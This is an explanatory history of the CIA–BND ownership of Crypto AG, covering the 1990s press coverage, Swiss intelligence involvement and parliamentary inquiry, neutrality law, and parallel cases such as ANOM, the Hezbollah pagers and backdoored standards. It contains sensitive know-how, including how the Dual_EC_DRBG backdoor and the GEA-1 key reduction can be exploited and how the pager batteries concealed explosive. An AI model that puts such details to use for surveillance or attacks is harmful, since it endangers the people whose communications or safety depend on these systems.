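Bühler came home traumatised and suspected that the Iranians knew more about his employer than he did. He told journalists he thought the company had done too little to free him. On 10 March Crypto AG dismissed him, telling him that his publicity was damaging the business. The CIA and the BND opposed the dismissal, as the Americans had opposed Frutiger's, and both times the objection proved right. Bühler began asking former colleagues about the machines and got in touch with Frutiger.

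Frutiger had secretly filed a criminal complaint about rigged equipment. The Swiss federal police investigated several times, questioning board members and having the machines examined, but found no evidence. Statistical tests were unlikely to reveal the weaknesses, given how the designers had hidden them. The result also depended on which machines were examined, since Crypto AG sold secure versions to Switzerland and a unit from Swiss government stock could have been sound.

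The company could now say that the police had cleared it. It also sued Bühler for suggesting that the Iranians might have been right. According to Der Spiegel, the company settled in November 1995, before a hearing that might have exposed embarrassing details, and Bühler refused to discuss the case afterwards. Crypto Museum puts the settlement at 250,000 francs but dates it before his television appearance in March 1994.

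### The press gets close

Writers had been working on the story for some time. James Bamford's 1982 book about the NSA drew partly on Friedman's correspondence with Hagelin. That February, a CIA officer, Richard Schroeder, spent several days going through Hagelin's study in Zug with Hagelin's permission. Visitors were told he was a historian. He sent the incriminating documents to CIA headquarters, so later authors could not use them.

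On 23 March 1994 Bühler correctly said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND, rather than Siemens, was behind Crypto AG. Frutiger appeared in the Swiss programme with his identity concealed. Around the same time the journalist Res Strehle published a book about the affair. Michael Grupe, who had succeeded Wagner as chief executive, also went on television and denied allegations he knew to be true. His performance was "credible, and may have saved the program", according to the CIA history.

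On 10 December 1995 the Baltimore Sun, the local paper for many NSA employees, published an investigation by Scott Shane and a colleague. They had obtained the minutes of the August 1975 meeting at Motorola, which listed Nora Mackebee, an NSA cryptologist, among the supposed consultants. The minutes were much stronger evidence than Bühler's suspicions because someone had written them at the time with no idea that they would matter. Former employees confirmed that Mackebee had also visited Zug.

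Crypto AG replied with a two-page statement. *Balto Sun Followup* (1995), a message from a reader of the newspaper to a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts, quotes its main phrases. The company called the allegations "pure invention" and "old hearsay", and said they dated back "25 or more years". The CIA and the BND had bought the company 25 years earlier. The statement also hinted that someone was spreading the rumours to harass the firm. Grupe blamed disgruntled employees. That description was partly true of Frutiger and Bühler, but their grievances did not make their allegations false.

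Der Spiegel came even closer in 1996, when it found that a Munich board member, Eugen Freiberger, had held all but six of the company's 6,000 shares in 1982. Another former director, Josef Bauer, said that he had worked for the trust company and had held his seat on behalf of Siemens. The reporters had traced the shares to Munich, but the explanation they found there was a prepared cover story.

Der Spiegel's main witness was a former Crypto AG employee it called Ernst Polzer. He said he had to clear his designs with the "people from Bad Godesberg", meaning the ZfCh, and remembered Mackebee insisting on particular encryption methods. Crypto Museum believes that Polzer was Frutiger. If so, he was also the hidden witness on Swiss television, and the public had fewer independent sources than it seemed. But Der Spiegel also interviewed Bob Newman, a Motorola engineer who had no quarrel with Crypto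 AG and had met Mackebee, who was introduced as a "consultant".

Some of the technical claims were easier to attack. Polzer said that certain machines added hidden information to the encrypted text that let an eavesdropper reconstruct the key. In a 1998 article, the journalist Wayne Madsen made a similar claim about the machines in general. Crypto Museum thinks that only the CSE-280 leaked its key this way, and that the other machines had weakened algorithms. A government that searched its equipment for a hidden key would therefore usually have found none, and might have concluded that the journalists were wrong about everything else.

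Outside experts did not treat the matter as settled either. In *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines* (2008), the security expert Schneier wrote that the truth was still unknown, and noted that European newspapers had covered the story about ten years earlier but American ones had hardly done so. In *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020), he wrote that the rigging had long been known and only the documents were new, though that was easier to say after reading them.

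### Who left, and why the others stayed

According to Miller, at least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts during the publicity of the 1990s, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. These were a small share of the countries Crypto AG had supplied, though Saudi Arabia and Italy had been among its largest customers. Iran, which had held the company's salesman for nine months, "resumed its purchase of CAG equipment almost immediately".

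The most obvious reason customers stayed is that they lacked proof. Egypt and Iran had suspicions but could not show how anyone read their messages. Experts in Argentina, in 1979, and in Yugoslavia could demonstrate that the encryption was weak, but they had no proof that someone had weakened it on purpose. Honest companies also sold weak encryption, so a flaw was only modest evidence of a conspiracy.

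As an invented example, suppose a ministry thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its supplier secretly works for a foreign power. It also believes that a corrupt supplier would always deliver a breakable machine, and that an honest one would do so by mistake 30 percent of the time. Then the ministry's experts break the machine. Out of 100 such suppliers, 10 would be corrupt and would all have sold breakable machines, as would 27 of the 90 honest ones. The chance that this supplier is corrupt has risen to 10 in 37, or 27 percent. The ministry should be much more worried than before, but an honest mistake is still the more likely explanation.

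The rule about masking flaws as errors was so useful to the owners because it kept the two explanations hard to tell apart. A prompt repair didn't help the ministry distinguish them either, because a corrupt supplier would offer one as quickly as an honest one. The best evidence of bad faith would have been a pattern of complaints from many countries, followed by repairs that also turned out to be weak. But each government saw only its own part of this pattern, because governments rarely tell others that their ciphers are broken. Argentina wanted Crypto AG to keep quiet as well.

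The excuses and Widman, the expert who delivered them, clearly mattered in Buenos Aires in 1982 and in Chile, but his skill cannot fully explain why customers kept buying. Wagner, who had no background in cryptography, had kept Italy and Argentina as customers before Widman arrived, and Grupe defended the company on television after the newspapers had most of the facts. Widman also failed to convince the Egyptians, who had the weakest technical case. He seems to have made the largest difference with customers whose experts knew enough to follow his argument but not enough to refute it.

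A dissatisfied customer also needed another supplier it could trust. Western intelligence services controlled or influenced many of Crypto AG's competitors, so Egypt probably gained less than it expected by moving to Mils. Gretag was the main exception, and Libya's purchases from it show that a customer could find a supplier outside that influence. But a ministry that could not evaluate Crypto AG's algorithms could not evaluate Gretag's either. If the ministry in the example put the risk with a new supplier at 20 percent, switching would reduce its risk by only 7 percentage points.

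For this small gain, it would have to replace a whole network. Two machines can exchange messages only if they use the same encryption, so a foreign ministry has to re-equip all its embassies at once or run two systems during the change, and it has to retrain its clerks. Miller's sources say that many governments, especially in less developed countries, never got round to replacing their Crypto AG equipment, and in 2020 more than a dozen still used it. Inertia explains these late users well, but it explains less about Iran, which was also buying new equipment.

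No source explains why Iran returned as a customer. Bühler's ignorance may have helped the company. The interrogators had nine months to get a confession out of a senior salesman who had nothing to confess, and they could have taken his failure to confess as a sign that the machines were sound. If the CIA was right that Iran mainly wanted a hostage, its return is even less surprising.

Only Argentina is known to have wanted to use the weakness against its neighbours. Any government with good cryptographers and neighbours that bought from Crypto AG could have had the same motive, but it would have had to find the flaw first, and most customers never did. The motive also explains only why Argentina kept quiet about the HC-500, since its navy still needed a secure machine for itself and believed that Wagner's repair had provided one.

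Customers also reassured one another without meaning to. Andreas Linde, who bought the international business in 2018, told Miller that its contracts with foreign governments had reassured him. He assumed that those governments had tested the products thoroughly and would have left if anything was wrong. A government could easily have reasoned the same way, and if enough of them did, a long customer list was very weak evidence that the machines were secure.

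By the late 1980s several governments were developing their own equipment instead of relying on a foreign supplier, and Crypto AG lost most of its Iraqi business because Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production. Public research on cryptography had made this easier and had also made it harder for the NSA to design weaknesses that academics would not find. In the following decades strong encryption became available in ordinary software. This took more business from Crypto AG than newspaper reports had, because customers could now replace its machines without deciding whether to believe the accusations.

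## What did neutral Switzerland know, and what did its neutrality guarantee?

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service knew from autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG. It used this knowledge to read other countries' messages itself, and told no defence minister until 2019. The evidence comes mainly from the 2020 report of the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, six members of parliament who oversee the intelligence services. The delegation questioned 32 current and former federal officials and could demand secret files.

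### The warning of 1977

The authorities got their first warning sixteen years earlier. In 1977, after losing his job at Crypto AG, Peter Frutiger approached the federal police through senior army officers he knew from military service. He told the police who owned the firm and that the owners had it weaken machines for export. The police consulted the army's signals office, which recommended obtaining a suspect machine abroad and analysing it. The office did not get access to one until 1982, through a neighbouring country that owned it.

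A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor conclusively refute the allegation. It had found that the machine's circuits did not match the description in the user documentation, which was a good reason to keep looking. But it concentrated on the machines Switzerland used and had no resources left for the police's question.

Swiss officials often narrowed the question to whether Switzerland's own equipment was secure. When the allegations returned in 1994, the defence minister asked the army's specialists whether the army's own machines were safe. A 2009 parliamentary hearing on cryptology also dealt with the security of Swiss equipment.

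### How the Swiss service joined in

In 1993 the Strategic Intelligence Service (SND), then part of the military, learned that Crypto AG exported "weak" machines, the Swiss term for machines whose messages could be read. It set out to break their encryption systematically, collecting customer lists and technical details of the algorithms. The army intercepted the encrypted messages for the SND, first from shortwave radio and later from communications satellites. The satellite system, Onyx, became fully operational in 2006, and decryption became part of the same process as interception.

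At first the SND was spying on a company in its own country. The delegation considers this lawful to the extent that it helped Switzerland learn about foreign states, but finds that the SND sometimes exceeded that limit. After the SND became a civilian office in 2001, it could keep its access only because the Americans agreed. The delegation therefore treats the later years as cooperation between two intelligence services and concludes that the Swiss authorities share responsibility for what Crypto AG did.

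The SND's leaders maintained that no such cooperation existed. The delegation rejects this and says the claim gave them an excuse for not informing their superiors. It does not disclose how the information reached the SND, but it thinks the Americans clearly understood that their operation was safer if the Swiss service knew about it. A host country that also reads the messages has little reason to expose the company.

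According to the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, Swiss authorities and the army benefited greatly from the decrypted messages in several cases, but it does not describe them. The SND could also trade its expertise with other foreign services. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, agreed in its reply of 26 May 2021 that the intelligence had been useful. The public cannot check these claims, but the delegation was criticising the service and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its success.

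Switzerland also benefited as a customer. Every check found that Crypto AG had sold the Swiss authorities secure machines, but that another Swiss manufacturer, which the Swiss press has named as Omnisec, had sold them insecure ones. What the SND had learned about Crypto AG helped Swiss specialists find and repair weaknesses in several types of equipment.

### Who did not hear about it

Within the SND, only its head, Fred Schreier, his successors and one or two others at a time knew the secret. The delegation's findings show how little other officials heard:

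| Recipient | What they heard from the services or the defence ministry |
|---|---|
| Defence minister Kaspar Villiger, March 1994 | A note on the Bühler affair that did not reveal the owners |
| Federal police, during their inquiry in the 1990s | That the SND had no sign of foreign services behind Crypto AG |
| The parliamentary delegation, 2007 | That many manufacturers weakened machines for the United States and some of its allies, and that Switzerland could benefit |
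| Markus Seiler, intelligence director, 2010 and 2017 | First that weak Crypto AG machines existed, later how the Swiss could exploit them |
| Defence minister Viola Amherd, August 2019 | That Crypto AG had worked with foreign services and the Swiss had used the weaknesses |

The 2007 briefing was accurate, but the delegation did not learn that one of these manufacturers was in Switzerland, or that the Swiss service knew of the weaknesses by agreement with the Americans.

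Sources conflict on whether Villiger was told who owned Crypto AG. According to the CIA's history, he learned it from Georg Stucky, a member of parliament who sat on the company's board. Other files confirm that the company's managers in Zug believed this conversation had taken place, though they may have assumed too much. Villiger told the delegation that he had probably talked to Stucky about the firm but did not remember hearing about its owners. Stucky denied having known that American intelligence owned it. The delegation could not settle the matter. The SND's note of March 1994 shows that Villiger's own service kept the secret from him, but he could still have heard it from Stucky.

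Seiler ran the Federal Intelligence Service (NDB), which replaced the SND and its domestic counterpart in 2010. In 2017 he refused to accept a subordinate's written note on the case with options for action. His deputy, Paul Zinniker, had known the secret since his time at the SND and supported doing nothing. Zinniker then led the NDB for several months and did not mention Crypto AG when he handed over to the next director, Jean-Philippe Gaudin.

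Gaudin heard about the case from others in spring 2019 and ordered an internal assessment, which was ready in mid-September. It described the relationship with the Americans in enough detail to show what was at stake, but Amherd did not receive it until February 2020. In November 2019 her ministry told the Federal Council that Swiss intelligence had never taken part directly, and Gaudin told the delegation that the affair belonged to the Cold War and that nobody should overrate its importance.

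### Destroyed files and eight boxes

Between 2011 and 2014, while moving to a new version of a database, the NDB irretrievably destroyed papers that the former domestic service had received from foreign partner services. The rules required it to keep such papers for 45 years. The defence ministry called the destruction lawful and cited a 2010 legal opinion. The delegation, which had commissioned it, replied that the opinion did not support the ministry's claim.

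Nobody has shown that any of these papers concerned Crypto AG. The delegation says only that it cannot be sure all the police files on the company survived, and that gaps will affect any later study of Swiss relations with foreign services.

The SND's own Crypto AG files survived. The service had converted a former wartime command bunker, known as a K-Anlage, into a private archive for its most sensitive papers. The Federal Archives had no access to it, and Gaudin learned of it only after more than a year in office. On 12 November 2019, the NDB received a first hint about further files, but it waited almost a month to follow it up. Its staff found eight boxes on 11 December. Nine days later, the defence ministry told the Federal Council in a paper that official documents hardly existed or could not be found.

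The delegation says these files survived partly because the SND's director, Hans Wegmüller, gave an order in 2001 to stop destroying records. It also argues that shredding files is a poor way to protect sources. A source's relatives or a foreign service may still know what the source did, and if the secret comes out, a service without records may expose the source further by mistake.

Niklaus Oberholzer, a former federal judge, wrote a fuller account of about 90 pages for the delegation, but it is secret. The delegation offered to show it only to the defence minister. The Federal Council declined to look at it unless all its members, the chancellor and the NDB's director could read it, so the government replied to the public report without having read the secret one.

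### The export case

Crypto AG's exports were subject to Swiss export controls until 2018. In December 2019 the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), part of the economics ministry, granted a general export licence to TCG Legacy, a successor firm. Less than two weeks later, an NDB official warned the ministry that this would look bad when the press reports appeared. On 20 December the economics minister, Guy Parmelin, had SECO suspend the general licences of TCG Legacy and of Crypto International, the successor firm that Andreas Linde had bought. On his ministry's instruction, SECO gave the firms no reason.

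On 25 February 2020 SECO filed a criminal complaint against persons unknown. It argued that a weak cipher machine must also have a function for breaking codes, and that Crypto AG had not declared this function when it applied to export its machines. The delegation's answer has several parts:

- A customer has no use for a codebreaking function that works only on its own messages, since it already knows what they say.
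- The Americans had developed the ability to break the machines' encryption abroad, so Crypto AG could not have exported it from Switzerland.
- Only strong encryption needs a licence. On SECO's theory, the same weakness would make a machine both subject to licensing and exempt from it.

SECO also cited a 2015 ordinance meant to keep Swiss surveillance equipment from repressive governments. But Crypto AG's weak machines exposed the messages of the governments that bought them, not those of their citizens.

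Swiss export controls were designed to keep dangerous goods from the wrong buyers, and if the delegation is right, a firm that secretly sold its customer a manipulated cipher machine did not break them. The licensing process could not have caught the firm either. SECO looked for outside expertise on such machines only in March 2020, after it had filed the complaint. The government's delegate for cybersecurity replied that tests would take a great deal of time, would hardly produce reliable results and would need the army's cryptologists. The defence ministry refused to provide them.

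Federal prosecutors had advised SECO against filing the complaint. The attorney general, Michael Lauber, thought the economics ministry wanted to hand off a politically awkward matter. After SECO filed it anyway, the police seized almost 400 machines, and in June the Federal Council authorised a prosecution. The council also postponed a decision on 15 individual export applications, 13 of them from Crypto International, until the criminal case was over. In August the firm asked the council to reconsider, without success.

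According to the government's reply to the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the prosecutors dropped the case in an order dated 8 December 2020. They assumed that Crypto AG had exported weakened machines and that intelligence services had used them to read foreign messages. But they regarded this as part of cooperation between Swiss and foreign intelligence, which had rested on a sufficient legal basis since 2002. SECO approved all the pending applications on 30 December and issued new general licences the next day.

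Swiss criminal law forbids secret intelligence work on Swiss soil against another state. According to the delegation, however, the offence no longer applies if the Swiss service takes part in the operation. The SND's participation therefore gave the operation legal protection, and it also meant that another intelligence service could read the messages.

The delegation called the suspension of the licences unlawful and held Parmelin and his ministry's general secretariat solely responsible. The Federal Council rejected this, maintaining that no firm has a right to a general licence and that SECO could not have known that Swiss involvement would provide a legal justification. This is a reasonable defence of SECO's officials, but it does not explain the Federal Council's own decision in June, because each of its members had held a copy of the NDB's internal assessment since 26 February. Parmelin,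 who held the one-year federal presidency in 2021, signed the government's reply that year.

### What the delegation wanted changed

The delegation accepted that the NDB and a foreign service may lawfully use a Swiss company together to spy on other countries, and none of its twelve recommendations asked for a ban on such operations. It wanted the defence ministry to inform the Federal Council about these cases, and the Federal Council to set criteria for which ones it would decide itself. It also wanted politicians to consider beforehand how an operation could affect foreign relations, Switzerland as a place to do business and the company's employees.

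The Federal Council agreed in part. It preferred a broader rule requiring intelligence officials to report anything of political importance, whether or not a Swiss company is involved. It also pointed out that the NDB already had to report its operations every year and had left this one out. That is a fair objection to relying on another reporting rule, since only the people who already know the secret can report it.

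In response to other recommendations, the government promised to maintain the army's ability to test encryption and break codes, and agreed that the NDB should keep an overview of past operations. The NDB postponed a transfer of the Crypto AG files to the Federal Archives, planned for February 2021, until it had worked out how to keep this overview. The government's reply is the latest entry on the Swiss Parliament's page about the inquiry.

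### Neutrality in law and as a policy

The law of neutrality comes mainly from two of the Hague Conventions of 1907, the fifth on land war and the thirteenth on naval war. It imposes duties on states, and most of these duties apply only during a war between other states. For example, a neutral state must not let the warring parties move troops or munitions across its territory.

The treaties leave private trade largely free. Under Article 7 of the fifth convention, a neutral state need not stop private firms from exporting arms, or anything else an army can use, to either side. Under Article 8, it also need not stop either side from using telephone and telegraph cables or radio equipment. If it restricts any of this, Article 9 requires it to apply the restrictions equally to both sides. It must also ensure that private owners of cables and radio equipment treat both sides equally.

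These rules would have allowed Crypto AG to supply Iran, Iraq or both during their war. The rules do not require a private seller to be impartial, or its products to work.

The Federal Council relied on this law when Fabian Molina, a Social Democratic member of parliament, raised the issue. It answered that Article 9 did not apply, because the case did not involve state restrictions on warring parties, and that it saw no breach of the convention. That reading of Article 9 is hard to fault, but the SND was part of the state, and it exchanged data with foreign services during years when the United States fought several wars. No published document shows that the SND gave a country at war useful military intelligence, but if it did, the legal question would concern Switzerland's own conduct rather than a private firm's exports.

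Neutrality is also a policy, meaning what a neutral state does beyond its legal duties, mostly in peacetime, so that others will trust it to stay out of a war. No treaty sets the content of this policy, and the Swiss government decides what it requires. Crypto AG's conduct mattered to neutrality policy because the company profited from this trust. The delegation writes that the same trust may make foreign intelligence services want to use Swiss firms as cover.

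The Federal Council said the affair had not damaged Swiss foreign policy or its credibility, since hardly any other state had reacted. But governments seldom complain in public that someone has read their messages, so their silence is weak evidence that they still trust Switzerland. The Social Democrats accused the government of waiting for the affair to pass. The delegation thought the operation could affect foreign and economic policy and the safety of employees who knew nothing about it, so it wanted ministers to decide such cases.

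Even the delegation does not think neutrality requires Switzerland to treat all countries alike in intelligence matters. It writes that Swiss law does not provide for equal treatment, because the Federal Council chooses which states the NDB spies on and which foreign services it works with. A critic can accept that unequal treatment is lawful and still object that customers had no reason to expect it from a country whose neutrality was a selling point.

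### The step that failed

A foreign ministry that chose Crypto AG because it was based in Switzerland might have reasoned that a neutral country had no interest in reading the ministry's messages, and so neither did a Swiss company. That follows only if the company shares the state's interests or the state makes sure that companies on its soil are as neutral as it is.

Neither was true. Foreign intelligence services could own a Swiss company, and the federal police closed their inquiry in 1995 without finding out who owned Crypto AG. The law of neutrality did not require the state to supervise what the company sold, and an export licence did not mean that anyone had tested the machine. From 1993 the argument's initial premise was also false, because a Swiss service was trying to read the customers' messages.

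Asking the Swiss authorities would not have helped a customer. In July 1997 the federal police, at Crypto AG's request, sent the company a letter summarising their inconclusive inquiry. The police could write it in good faith because the SND had kept the truth from them. A customer who saw the letter would have read an honest statement that another part of the neutral state knew was incomplete.

Customers of Swiss exporters trusted a foreign supplier with their encryption, but the delegation recommended that the Swiss government buy none from foreign suppliers, because it has almost no influence over whether they can be trusted. It said a Swiss supplier should develop and build its equipment in Switzerland, let the government control the parts of the process that affect security, and be demonstrably in Swiss hands.

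The Federal Council agreed to do this where possible, but said that it could not inspect Apple's iPhones and that foreign firms supplied all the encryption it used for its two lower levels of classified information. Only one Swiss-controlled company still offered such products, and a contract could not prevent its owners from selling it to foreigners. Crypto AG would have failed the ownership test for decades. The Swiss authorities could still buy from it safely because they could examine its machines and influence their design, which few of its foreign customers could do.

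## Was Crypto AG an exception?

No other known operation of this kind ran for 48 years or sold to more than 120 countries, but the method was less unusual. Police forces and intelligence services have run their own suppliers, pressed independent firms to weaken their products, and helped put weaknesses into technical standards that many manufacturers follow. The closest precedent for one side secretly using a verifier is from the 1990s, when the United States reportedly used a UN weapons inspectorate to eavesdrop on Iraq, the country under inspection.

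### Phones from the FBI

In 2018 the FBI shut down Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold encrypted phones to drug traffickers. One of its former distributors was facing charges and had been developing a successor called ANOM. The distributor offered ANOM to the FBI in the hope of a lighter sentence, and received $120,000 plus almost $60,000 for expenses.

*Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (Cheviron, 2021), by an FBI agent on the case, describes how the ANOM phones worked. The FBI, the Australian police and the informant built a master key into the encryption, and the key was attached to every message. Phones outside the United States also sent a hidden copy of each message to a server abroad. That server removed ANOM's encryption, applied the FBI's own and passed the copy to a second server, where agents could read it. This method didn't require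 breaking a cipher, so it could work even if the encryption was sound.

The informant gave the first phones to three former Phantom Secure distributors with connections to organised crime, mainly in Australia. This trial began in October 2018 and involved about fifty phones. The distributors knew they were supplying criminals but did not know they were working for the FBI, so they were unwitting in the intelligence sense. They and later sellers promoted ANOM as "designed by criminals for criminals".

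The FBI also needed a country to host the server. Australia's court order did not allow its police to share the messages abroad, and the FBI had excluded phones in the United States from its own collection. The FBI arranged for a third country to copy the server and send the data three times a week. The Lithuanian broadcaster LRT (2025), citing Finnish and German media and a Vilnius court ruling, reported that the country was Lithuania and that the server was in Šiauliai.

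ANOM grew fastest when its competitors got into trouble. It had about 3,000 active users in March 2021, when American prosecutors charged the head of Sky Global, a rival supplier, and that company shut down. Two months later ANOM had almost 9,000. Customers with good reason to distrust one supplier had moved to another that was worse for them. Also in March 2021, an anonymous blogger who had tested an ANOM phone warned that it was compromised and sent data through the United States, but the operation continued until the police ended it in June.

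The police then announced the operation themselves. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates* (2021) gives final totals of more than 12,000 devices, 27 million messages and 800 arrests. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, all eight distributors it had extradited, out of 17 indicted, pleaded guilty. Cheviron said one aim was to "shake the confidence in this entire industry". Crypto AG's owners wanted the opposite, because their access depended on customers continuing to trust Swiss machines.

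### Pagers from Mossad

The companies behind the pagers that exploded in Lebanon on 17 September 2024 existed to injure their customers. Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese armed group, had switched to pagers early that year after realising that Israel was listening to its mobile phones. Here too, the customer turned to rigged equipment because it had good reason to distrust another technology.

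A Reuters investigation, republished in Dawn as *How Israel's bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024), reports that the makers of the pager's battery squeezed a thin sheet containing six grams of plastic explosive between two cells and used a strip of highly flammable material as the detonator. The strip had no metal parts, unlike an ordinary detonator, which is a small metal cylinder that shows up on an X-ray. Hezbollah put the pagers through airport scanners in February and found nothing suspicious.

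The explosive and its wrapping took up about a third of the pack, so the pack held much less charge than a 35-gram battery should. A weak battery, like a weak algorithm, can have an innocent explanation, and Hezbollah kept handing out pagers until hours before the attack even though it had noticed that the batteries ran down too quickly.

The pager carried the name of Gold Apollo, a real Taiwanese company. Fortune (2024) quoted the company's statement that it had only licensed its brand, and that BAC Consulting in Budapest made and sold the model. The German broadcaster DW relayed a Hungarian report that a Bulgarian company, Norta Global, was behind the deal. It also relayed a New York Times report that BAC was part of an Israeli front with at least two more shell companies. Gold Apollo lent its reputation to a product it did not control, much as Switzerland did for Crypto AG.

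The planners also prepared for a buyer who might research the battery. No other product used it, so they created a website, two online shops and discussions in battery forums to make it look established. "I know this product," one user wrote in April 2023. A former Israeli intelligence officer told Reuters that a buyer who searches for a product and finds nothing will become suspicious.

In CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*, two retired agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said that Mossad had made the explosive pagers sold to Hezbollah. It hired the saleswoman Hezbollah already dealt with, who did not know she was working for Mossad. By September 2024, Hezbollah had about 5,000 of the pagers. It had also bought more than 16,000 walkie-talkies with explosive batteries. Mossad set off the pagers that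 month and some of the walkie-talkies the next day, after waiting ten years to use them. The agents said Mossad set off the pagers when it did because Hezbollah seemed to be growing suspicious.

SpyTalk, a publication about intelligence, criticised the broadcast as a story Mossad could have written itself. The agents' claim that most of the blasts hurt only the person carrying the device needs particular caution. Reuters counted 39 dead and more than 3,400 wounded over the two days, while CBS reported about 30 dead, including two children.

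### Firms that services influenced

Gretag, the Swiss rival whose new machines produced messages the NSA could rarely read, stopped selling to foreign governments in 1987. According to Crypto Museum's *Omnisec*, Gretag's owner, the chemical company Ciba-Geigy, was uncomfortable with the secrecy and with pressure from intelligence services. A new Swiss firm, Omnisec, took over Gretag's customers and most of its designs.

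In November 2020 the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that the CIA and the NSA had controlled Omnisec for many years and that Omnisec had sold rigged equipment. A government that had avoided Crypto AG by choosing Gretag, Omnisec's predecessor, could therefore have ended up with a compromised supplier without deciding to switch. The Swiss journalist Daniel Stern had doubts for years about where Omnisec's capital came from but never found proof.

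It is unclear what the control consisted of. The CIA papers describe Omnisec's first owner, Urs Ingold, as a patriot who saw himself as part of a Western alliance. This suggests cooperation but does not show who gave the orders. Ueli Maurer, a professor at the technical university ETH Zurich, advised the company from 1988 to 2015. After earlier denials, he confirmed that the NSA had approached him in 1989 and said he had turned it down.

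SRF's findings concern the OC-500 series of devices. Swissinfo reports that the buyers included several Swiss federal agencies and UBS, the country's largest bank, and that the authorities noticed the weakness only in the mid-2000s. Switzerland's own intelligence agencies were also customers, according to an agency report carried by SpaceWar. Buying from a domestic supplier therefore gave Swiss customers no special protection. UBS told SRF it had no indication that sensitive data had been exposed, and it is unclear whether anyone warned the bank.

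The CIA papers also cast doubt on the Swiss police investigation of Crypto AG in the 1990s. Swiss military officials told the CIA they could ensure that the official results "will show no manipulation of the gear". If the police asked ETH for help, the officials said, they could handle four of the five mathematicians likely to be involved. Crypto Museum takes this to mean that most of ETH's professors were cooperating, but the evidence doesn't establish that, since the officials may have been boasting. Still, a customer who relied on an independent Swiss examination would not have known about the offer.

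Mils Elektronik, the Austrian firm that Egypt turned to after Crypto AG, had also moved to a neutral country to sell more freely. Crypto Museum's *Mils Electronic* traces the firm to Willi Reichert, a German engineer in Trier who made equipment for one-time tapes. The German authorities agreed to buy a fixed number of machines each year if he did not seek new foreign customers, a deal that resembled Hagelin's first understanding with the Americans. NATO export rules later made it hard to sell to Egypt, Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, and in the mid-1960s Reichert moved the business to Austria.

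According to leaked BND and CIA documents, Western intelligence services controlled Mils for some years, though Crypto Museum says the extent and duration of that control are unclear. A service that controlled the machine used to punch the one-time tapes could make the tapes predictable or keep copies of them. No published evidence shows that either happened at Mils.

The Dutch electronics company Philips sold Türkiye a weakened variant of the Aroflex, a cipher machine that NATO itself used. According to Bart Jacobs, who revealed the Maximator alliance, the Americans pushed the sale through against the wishes of the BND and the Dutch codebreakers. Türkiye was a NATO member, so the dispute repeated the partners' quarrel over selling weakened machines to allies.

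The NSA also intervened over a Dutch pocket teletype, a portable device for sending text. The device originally used DES, a published American encryption standard. ScienceBlogs' *How the NSA weakened an encryption device* reports that the agency insisted on a different cipher, which a later research paper found easy to crack.

### Standards with a hidden weakness

An intelligence service can use a standard to reach the customers of many manufacturers without owning any of the companies. TETRA is a European radio standard used by police forces, railways and power companies. Its encryption algorithms were secret until researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, extracted them from a Motorola radio. In 2023 they reported that one algorithm, TEA1, accepts an 80-bit key but reduces it to 32 bits before using it. At a billion trials a second, trying every key then takes about four seconds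 instead of about 38 million years.

ETSI, the European body responsible for the standard, rejected the word "backdoor" and said that export controls had determined the strength of the encryption. That may well be why the algorithm was weak. But a buyer who read "80-bit key" could not learn about the reduction, because the specification was secret.

The same kind of hidden shorter key weakened GEA-1, which encrypted mobile phone data from the late 1990s. It has a 64-bit key and three shift registers of 31, 32 and 33 cells. European researchers who obtained the secret specification reported in 2021 that the first and third registers could start in only 2⁴⁰ combined positions, although their 64 cells allow 2⁶⁴. An attacker with a short stretch of known keystream can prepare a table for the remaining register, then run through those 2⁴⁰ positions looking for a match.

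To test whether the weakness was accidental, the researchers generated similar designs at random. The weakness appeared so rarely that one of them compared the odds to those of winning the German lottery twice in a row. ETSI again cited export rules. It had told manufacturers in 2013 to stop supporting GEA-1, but the researchers still found it in recent phones.

The third standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, generates the random numbers from which other programs make their keys. The US standards institute, NIST, published it in 2006. It uses points on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding together that many copies of it. This is easy, but with a large enough curve nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the number.

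The standard fixes two points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s. At each step, it computes s·P and takes the result's horizontal coordinate as its new secret, t. It then computes t·Q and outputs that point's horizontal coordinate, leaving off 16 bits. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d·Q. An eavesdropper who has this number and sees one output can try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits to recover the point t·Q, and then multiply it by d:

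d·(t·Q) = t·(d·Q) = t·P

The horizontal coordinate of t·P is the generator's next secret, which lets the eavesdropper compute all of its later output. Without d, the output is unpredictable for practical purposes, so this backdoor works only for someone who knows d.

In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator standardized by the US agency NIST, could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. They could not tell whether anyone had done so. In 2013 the New York Times reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had written the standard and pushed it through. NIST withdrew it the following year. Reuters also reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly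 weakening anything.

A backdoor can also come under someone else's control. Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used the generator with its own Q. In 2015 it found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers established that someone had replaced that Q in 2012. Whoever chose the new Q could have known the matching d and read customers' encrypted traffic.

### Eavesdropping through UN inspectors

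After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts and much of its equipment from governments, especially the United States. In the mid-1990s it began intercepting Iraqi communications to find out where officials were moving hidden material. UNSCOM didn't tell Iraq, but the inspectors at least knew about this eavesdropping and could claim that it served their mandate.

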